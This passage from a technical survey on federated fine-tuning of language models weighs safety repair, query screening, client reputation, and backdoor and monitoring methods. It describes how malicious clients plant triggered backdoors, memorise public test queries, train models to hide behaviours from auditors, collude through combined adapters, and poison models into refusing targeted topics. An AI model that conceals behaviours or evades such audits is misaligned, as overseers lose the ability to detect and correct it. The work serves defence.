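Ye and colleagues also repaired models that the server had built with the median, Krum, FoolsGold and other aggregation rules. The models' MD-Judge scores ranged from 24% to 28% before repair and from 82% to 88% after it. Krum's model was the safest before repair and the least safe afterwards. The choice of rule evidently mattered very little. But none of the rules had protected the model before repair, so the experiment didn't measure what repair would add to screening that works.

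One argument for screening is that a repair after the last round comes late. Until then, the server sends every client an unrepaired model in each round, and clients that use the model during training are exposed to the damage. Repairing the model every round takes a lot of compute. In the standard experiment, the three clients in a round train for a total of 30 steps, while the full repair takes 500. Even Noh and Baek's shortened repair took 160 minutes over the whole run, longer than the 140 minutes of federated training. The shortened repair used 10.7 GPU-hours, about five times what it would take to judge every client's answers to AdvBench, though screening would also need GPU time to generate the answers.

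Whoever repairs the model also has to anticipate the harm. A general set of refusals may do little for a model that has learned to give reckless investment advice if none of the examples concern investments. Screening has the same weakness if no query covers the subject, but when a client fails on other queries, the server excludes its whole update, including the harmful behavior that no query tested. Repair also doesn't identify the malicious clients, so they return in the next round.

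Frequent repair might itself do harm. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), a study of ordinary fine-tuning, reports that retraining for safety only partly reverses earlier damage and often makes a model slightly less useful. Retraining sometimes increased the share of unsafe behaviour, apparently because the model already had robust safeguards. A server that repairs its model every round as a precaution should therefore test it before and after each repair. The tests should include harmless questions that look dangerous, which neither federated repair study used.

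How long a repair lasts is the biggest unknown. Ye and colleagues did no further training after their repair. A repair is itself a form of fine-tuning, and there is no obvious reason it should survive later training better than the original safety training did.

Noh and Baek come closest to testing durability. Their model went through 50 cycles of training on partly harmful data, each followed by a short repair, and finished with a high score, so repeated repair can offset that amount of harmful training. But they report only the final score, so it is unclear how much safety the model lost between repairs. If it lost 20 points each time, it would soon become unsafe again once the server stopped the repairs.

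Clients might slow the loss of safety by mixing safety examples into their training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared several methods for keeping old skills while a model learns new ones, using Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. DER, which replays stored examples during the new training, worked best and preserved safety even when much of the new data was harmful. In a federation, the server could send the stored examples out with the model. A malicious client would ignore them, so this too protects only against accidental loss of safety.

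Repair currently has better evidence than screening with queries, since two groups have shown that repair makes a federated language model much safer and nobody has published such a result for screening. Using both makes more sense where the server can see individual updates. Screening would remove the worst updates, leaving less for repair to undo, and repair would deal with harmful material spread too thinly to show in any one client's answers.

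### Warnings, retests and readmission

*PoCQ* (2026), a scheme for federations without a central server, treats a rejected update as evidence of bad intentions but not proof, because an honest participant with unusual data can fail too. Its first safeguard is a warm-up period. Updates vary a lot at the start of training, so participants' reputations stay fixed for a set number of rounds. Otherwise, honest participants could lose their good standing before the rules took effect.

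After a client's first failure, the server could leave its update out of that round and test the same adapter again on new queries. Retesting takes little extra work and can greatly reduce false accusations. In the earlier example with 1% malicious clients, only 16% of the clients that failed the test were malicious. If the errors in the two tests were independent, 78% of those that failed both would be malicious, and the server would still catch 90% of the malicious clients. In practice, an honest client that fails because of its unusual data may well fail again, so the improvement would be smaller.

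If the client fails the retest, the server should send it a warning that lists the queries it failed and the answers it gave. The client may quickly find the cause, such as a folder of abusive messages in its training data. It can then clean the data and return in a later round. The server should stop using the queries it has disclosed, since a client could otherwise train on them and pass the next test without fixing anything else.

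A client that disputes the result needs someone to appeal to. No known study of federated learning tests an appeal procedure, but one possible procedure is to have people who know the client's field read the disputed answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They could also compare these answers with those of the global model the client received, to check whether the weakness was there before the client trained it. The reviewers would have to keep the answers confidential, because a local model's answers may contain pieces of the client's private data.

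Repeated failures could lead to suspension. *PoCQ* suspends a participant whose reputation falls below a minimum. For a fixed number of rounds, the participant can't submit updates or vote, and then it returns with its reputation reset to the starting value. The reset helps honest participants who were suspended, but it also erases an attacker's record after each suspension.

Other schemes lower a client's reputation after a failure and let it recover gradually. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every client starts with a reputation of 1. After a round that damages the model, the server multiplies each participant's reputation by a factor below 1. After a successful round, it multiplies by a factor slightly above 1, with the result capped at 1. With factors of 0.5 and 1.05, for example, a client would need 15 successful rounds to recover from one damaging round. Because the server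 assesses the round as a whole, honest clients also lose reputation when an attacker in the same round damages the model. A server can avoid this by testing each client separately.

In the simulations of *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), reputation likewise fell quickly when a participant began to misbehave and recovered slowly when one improved. Slow recovery penalises attackers who alternate between good and bad behaviour, but it also penalises honest clients that the system misjudges. In these simulations, about one in five discarded updates was good.

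A compromise would be to readmit a suspended client at a low weight, test each of its updates on the full query set for a while, and restore its normal weight after it passes a fixed number of times. If an appeal shows that the judge was wrong, the server should restore the client's weight at once and delete the failure from its record.

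## Clients that pass the test and still make the shared model unsafe

When a client passes the test, the server includes its model in the average at full weight, along with any harmful behavior that the questions missed. A pass shows only that the model, tested alone, gave safe answers to one list of questions. The client may have known the questions in advance. Its model may produce harmful output only under conditions that the list doesn't cover, or only after the server combines it with other clients' models. The output may also be harmful in a way that the judge doesn't count.

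If careless training has weakened the refusals of a client's model, the server's test queries will probably detect it, even if the queries are public. A good score is much weaker evidence of safety when the client is malicious, because such a client can adapt to whatever it knows about the test.

### How many harmful models a fixed list catches

The closest measurement concerns companies that let customers fine-tune their models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) collected five harmless fine-tuned models and eight harmful ones, choosing attacks in which no single training example looks harmful. A language model acting as an auditor gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. One of its tools was a fixed benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, much like a screening server's query set.

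| What the auditor could use | Harmful models caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Its own questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, own questions and fixed benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| All tools, including a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 56.2% | 60.1% |

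A federated server has no access to its clients' data, so only the first two rows apply. With the benchmark alone, the auditor caught fewer than one in five harmful models. It did even worse when it wrote its own questions, presumably because it had no information about what to look for.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for most clients. Several of the harmful models misbehaved only when a prompt had a special form, whereas the malicious clients in the federated experiments trained on openly harmful answers and should be easier to catch. The figures are also rough, because each row is based on 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm.

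### Clients that know the queries

AdvBench's 520 queries are public, so a client can train its model to refuse all of them, whatever else the model has learned. A perfect score is then no evidence of how the model responds to other requests, because the test only covers queries it was trained on. An honest client can also get an inflated score if it trains on a public safety dataset that includes the queries.

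The standard remedy is to use held-out queries, which the server never publishes or sends to clients. This is easy when the server runs the test itself and impossible when clients test themselves. The server can also keep the public queries and compare the two scores. Let s be a model's safe-response rate on the known queries and h its rate on the held-out ones, with the subscript k for the client's model and 0 for the global model it received. The client's gap is then

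Gₖ = (sₖ − hₖ) − (s₀ − h₀)

The second bracket subtracts the global model's own difference between the sets, which allows for one set being harder than the other. Suppose each set has 260 queries, and the global model scores 95% on the known set and 94% on the held-out set. A client returns a model that scores 98% and 80%, so its gap is 18 − 1 = 17 points. The standard error of the 18-point difference is 2.6 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A server that checked only the combined score would miss the problem, because the client's 89% would pass a minimum of 85%.

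A large gap between a client's scores on the public and held-out queries shows that its model has learned the public ones, but doesn't show why. A small gap proves little, because with 260 queries in each set and rates near 95%, a gap of less than about five points is hard to distinguish from chance. A client that never saw the public queries may have no gap, however unsafe its model is, so the held-out score must still meet the pass mark.

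Held-out queries help only if they are really new. If the operator writes them by changing a few words in AdvBench prompts, a client that trained on AdvBench has in effect trained on them too. Queries also leak, so the server has to replace them regularly. This limits how long a leak is useful, but someone has to keep writing good queries, and a new set may have its own gaps.

Rewording or translating the old queries takes less work than writing new ones. A model that has memorised refusals to particular English sentences may comply when the server sends the same request in other words or in Korean. But the subjects stay the same, so a client that has trained on many versions of each request may still pass, and the new versions don't cover harms that the original list left out. Honest clients' models may also refuse less reliably in some languages, so the server should also test the global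 model on the translated queries for comparison.

A client's model that refuses harmful requests it has never seen has learned something useful, but a model can also learn to conceal a behaviour when it is asked new questions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to admit to these when questioned. After this training, the models also confessed far less often on 50 prompts that the training had not included. New questions can therefore expose a model that has memorised its answers, but they may not expose one that has learned to conceal its behaviour more generally.

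### Behaviour that depends on a condition

A backdoor's trigger can be a rare word, a phrase or a whole topic. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models are hard to detect because they behave normally under almost all conditions. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that poisoned training data could reliably plant backdoors in adapters.

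*FedGraph* shows how well a trigger can hide an attack. Its experiments used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and averaged their updates with FedAvg. Some attacks taught Llama 2-7B to refuse ordinary requests. Depending on the attack, the global model refused 40% to 91% of requests with the trigger, but at most about 1% without it.

Attacks that made the model comply with harmful requests were much less well hidden. The same model complied with 43% to 57% of AdvBench requests with the trigger and with 40% to 47% without it. The attackers wanted the model to comply only when triggered, but a plain list of harmful queries would have exposed the damage in the global model. Conditional behaviour is a serious gap in the test, though attackers don't always manage to exploit it.

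A little arithmetic shows how much a list can cover. Suppose that the server draws m queries at random from the harmful requests people will make, and that the model answers a share p of such requests unsafely. The chance that all m answers are safe is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

A model with a perfect score on 520 queries could still give an unsafe answer to about one harmful request in 175, since the upper bound p is just under 0.6%. If the judge catches only three quarters of unsafe answers, the bound rises to about 0.8%.

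The bound holds only if the test queries come from the same population as users' requests. AdvBench is not a random sample of those requests, so a model can score perfectly on it and still often give unsafe answers to medical questions or to requests in Arabic.

The same formula gives the chance that a rare condition turns up in the test at all.

| How often the condition occurs | Chance that 520 random queries include it | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
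|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | about 3 million |

A client may pass even when the condition appears in the test. One unsafe answer in 520 lowers the safe-response rate by 0.2 percentage points, so a server that permits a fall of five points would fail the client only after 26 additional unsafe answers. To find conditional behaviour, the server has to check individual answers as well as the total. If a client's model starts complying with one harmful query, the server could ask ten variations of that query to see whether the failure repeats.

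Drawing new random queries for every test makes the server more likely to trigger a hidden behaviour. A client in a federation of ten faces about 30 tests over 100 rounds, or 15,600 queries in all. If its model has the hidden behaviour every time, the chance that at least one query meets a one-in-10,000 condition rises from 5% in a single test to 79% over all 30. With a fixed set of queries, the chance stays at 5% however often the server repeats the test.

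None of this helps against a secret phrase the attacker made up, since no random sample of ordinary requests will contain it. A careless client's model is more likely to misbehave under conditions that the server can anticipate. For example, a company that trains on abusive Korean messages may return a model that misbehaves mainly in Korean, and a few dozen Korean queries would probably reveal the problem.

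An honest client can also introduce a backdoor that someone else planted in its data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) defends federations in which poisoned examples are scattered among the data of well-meaning clients. It has the clients cooperate to find these examples, because one client's data may not be enough for an effective defence. An honest client would probably help to investigate, but its backdoored local model would pass a list of plain queries just as an attacker's would.

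### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Researchers have developed several ways to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Many compare a fine-tuned model with a clean one. This suits a server that screens individual clients, because the server has both the base model and each client's adapter.

Microsoft's scanner tries to extract pieces of poisoned training data that the model has memorised, then tests recurring strings as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner works best on fixed triggers and may miss ones that vary or depend on context. It also works only if the model has memorised the poisoned data, and a client's ten training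 steps in one round may be too few for that.

Other methods don't run the model at all. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate 20 statistics from an adapter's changes to one layer, such as how much a single direction dominates each change. For each of three model families, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier correctly labelled all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters. But the poisoned test adapters used the same two types of trigger as the training examples, and the attackers didn't try to evade the classifier. With only 50 clean test adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%.

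*FedGraph* is the only one of these detectors that its developers tested on federated updates. It assumes that malicious clients with a shared goal send updates that resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. The server links clients with similar updates, describes each client's position in the resulting network and gives no weight to clients outside the main group. Its average detection accuracy was 95.5%, and it wrongly flagged 2.33% of honest clients.

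Its abstract reports attack success rates consistently below 10%, but the detailed results for Llama include rates of 21% for one attack on harmful requests and 15% and 18% for two refusal attacks. The method also assumes that malicious updates resemble one another, whereas Ye and colleagues found that they formed no visible cluster. That assumption gives no reason to expect the method to catch a lone attacker.

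Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger missing from those prompts. The researchers then run both models on a second, more varied set of prompts and look for large differences between them. Prompts that are only close to the trigger also produce such differences. In one example, the trigger is an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and an ordinary sentence about Hogwarts is enough to raise suspicion.

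This makes the coverage problem easier. If a trigger appears in one in 10,000 prompts and prompts near it are 100 times as common, then one in 100 prompts is near the trigger, and a random sample of 520 will almost certainly include one. Haselhorst and colleagues scored how well the ten most suspicious groups of prompts pointed to the hidden behaviour in eight backdoored models, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order.

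However, the researchers had deliberately placed a few groups in the second collection near triggers, so a less lucky choice of prompts might do worse. Each suspect also needs its own imitation, trained on about 60 times as many examples as a client uses in one round. Training imitations of 300 local models would be too much work, but training one for an occasional check of the global model is feasible.

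Attackers can adapt to these methods as well. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods that examine changes in a model's weights, its internal activity or its output probabilities. The best method turned weight changes into lists of words, and in 11 of 12 settings the first ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. But a server would not know which word to look for, as the researchers did. Each type of method also failed on some models built to evade it.

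They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also occurred in these harmless controls. A server could similarly flag an honest client whose data merely mention a suspicious phrase, so it should check that the phrase changes the model's behaviour before accusing the client.

### Safe adapters that become unsafe together

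A model's answers don't change in proportion to its weights, so two updates can together have an effect that neither has alone. If the server averages the LoRA matrices B and A separately, the new model also contains products of one client's B and another client's A, which tests of individual clients don't cover.

Clients that pass the test seem to make the shared model unsafe by accident only rarely. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that ten merges of ordinary task-specific models complied with almost no harmful requests from AdvBench when nobody attacked them. *AlignMerge* (2025), however, found a small but important set of safety failures after simple merging.

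Combinations deliberately designed to be unsafe can be far worse. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that merging raised the share of harmful responses from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%, even though each source model tested about as safe as an unmodified one. In *Colluding LoRA* (2026), adapters that were harmless on their own made a model unsafe when combined, even without a special prompt.

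Those attacks merged a chosen set of finished models, but attackers in a federation don't choose which clients the server draws. If two of ten clients are colluding and the server draws three at random each round, both take part in fewer than 7% of rounds. Their updates could still combine in the global model, because each round builds on the last. Nobody seems to have tested how well such an attack works after honest clients' updates dilute it and training continues for many rounds.

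The obvious countermeasure is to test the combined model before releasing it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may behave unsafely even when the models they were made from do not, and that nobody can test them on every possible input. A public website may let users combine adapters as they like, but the server only has to test the one combination it is about to release, even though twenty clients can form more than a million groups. The test still can't reveal harms that its queries don't cover, or behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger they don't contain.

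If every client passes the test but the combined model fails, the server can rebuild the model several times, leaving out a different client each time. For example, suppose the model built from clients A, B and C gives safe responses 60% of the time. The rate is 94% without A, 93% without B and 55% without C. A and B are evidently harmful only in combination, so the server can leave out either one. The method works less well when two clients are each harmful alone, because removing one leaves the other's harm in place.

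In a round of three clients, the comparison takes another 1,560 AdvBench answers, but the server needs to run it only after a failure. The comparison can't show whether A and B planned the effect. Updates from two honest clients could interact badly by accident, so the server should first check whether it happens again in later rounds. Under secure aggregation, the server can't make the comparison because it can't subtract one client's update.

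### Harm that the queries don't ask about

A judge that looks for harmful content will count a refusal as safe, even when the question was legitimate. A client can exploit this by teaching the model to refuse certain people or subjects. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) found that one malicious client in ten made the global model refuse about 59% of questions on targeted topics while its score on harmful queries stayed high.

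General control questions, which catch a model that refuses too much, can easily miss a narrow bias. If one ordinary question in 500 concerns the targeted topic, a random set of 250 controls has only a 39% chance of including at least one question on it. Even if the set includes one, a single extra refusal would lower the answer rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

Paired questions are a more sensitive test. The server sends the client's model the same question twice, changing only the group or subject, such as the patient's ethnicity or the political party. If a model refused 59% of questions about one group and 2% about another, then with 50 pairs it would refuse about 30 questions about the first group and one about the second, a difference the operator would easily notice. But the operator has to think of the right groups beforehand. A client that targets graduates of one university would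 probably pass a test about ethnicity and politics.

A model could refuse every request for help building a bomb and still have one of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, which include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model question each of their 56 models and make ten guesses about what was wrong. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

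That is a good reason to include varied, open-ended prompts in the test as well as harmful requests. But all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. The gains from varied prompts were large for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but mostly disappeared for models that had learned it from example conversations and had the strongest training against disclosing it.

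Careless clients can also cause harm that the test does not score, such as reckless investment advice or insecure code. They have no reason to hide it from the server, so the test has a fair chance of detecting it once the operator adds suitable questions.

### Monitoring after release

Users will send the global model far more requests than any test includes. If a service handles a million requests a day, a condition that occurs once in 10,000 requests will come up about 100 times daily. Monitoring can therefore catch behaviour that testing before release would almost certainly miss, although by then it may have harmed the first users who triggered it.

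In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) monitor the adapter while the model is running. They found that about 5% of the places where an adapter connects to the model are stable on ordinary prompts but spike sharply when a trigger is present. Their monitor rejected 98.49% of malicious inputs in standard tests, with a small error rate on clean ones. The monitor works with the adapter separate from the base model, because merging the two weakens the signal.

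Even a low false-positive rate matters when triggers are rare. If the monitor wrongly rejected 1% of clean inputs, it would block about 10,000 harmless requests a day in this example to stop 98 or 99 malicious ones. The operator might do better to record the alarms and look for patterns than to block every request that raises one.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compare the fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model. They extract the main directions of change, which tend to correspond to newly learned behaviours, and flag prompts whose internal activity aligns with those directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that this method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in some tests, with false alarms below 1%. Honest training also creates new behaviours, so in a federation the method might flag a clinic's ordinary medical questions as readily as triggered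 requests.

Both monitors may miss biased refusals that have no unusual trigger. To detect these, the operator needs user complaints or regular comparisons of how often the model refuses different groups. Users' prompts may be as private as the training data, so the monitoring should run on the client's own equipment and report only counts, unless a user agrees to share an example. A malicious client can suppress its own reports but not those from other clients that use the same global model.

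When monitoring reveals a new problem, the server can return to an earlier global model that doesn't have it and expand the query set with the prompts that exposed the problem. It can also run those prompts on saved copies of the local models to find out which client introduced the behaviour. An adapter with 3.41 million weights takes up about seven megabytes, so all the local and global adapters from 100 rounds with three clients each would fit in three gigabytes. The main drawback is that saved adapters can reveal training data for as long as the server keeps them.
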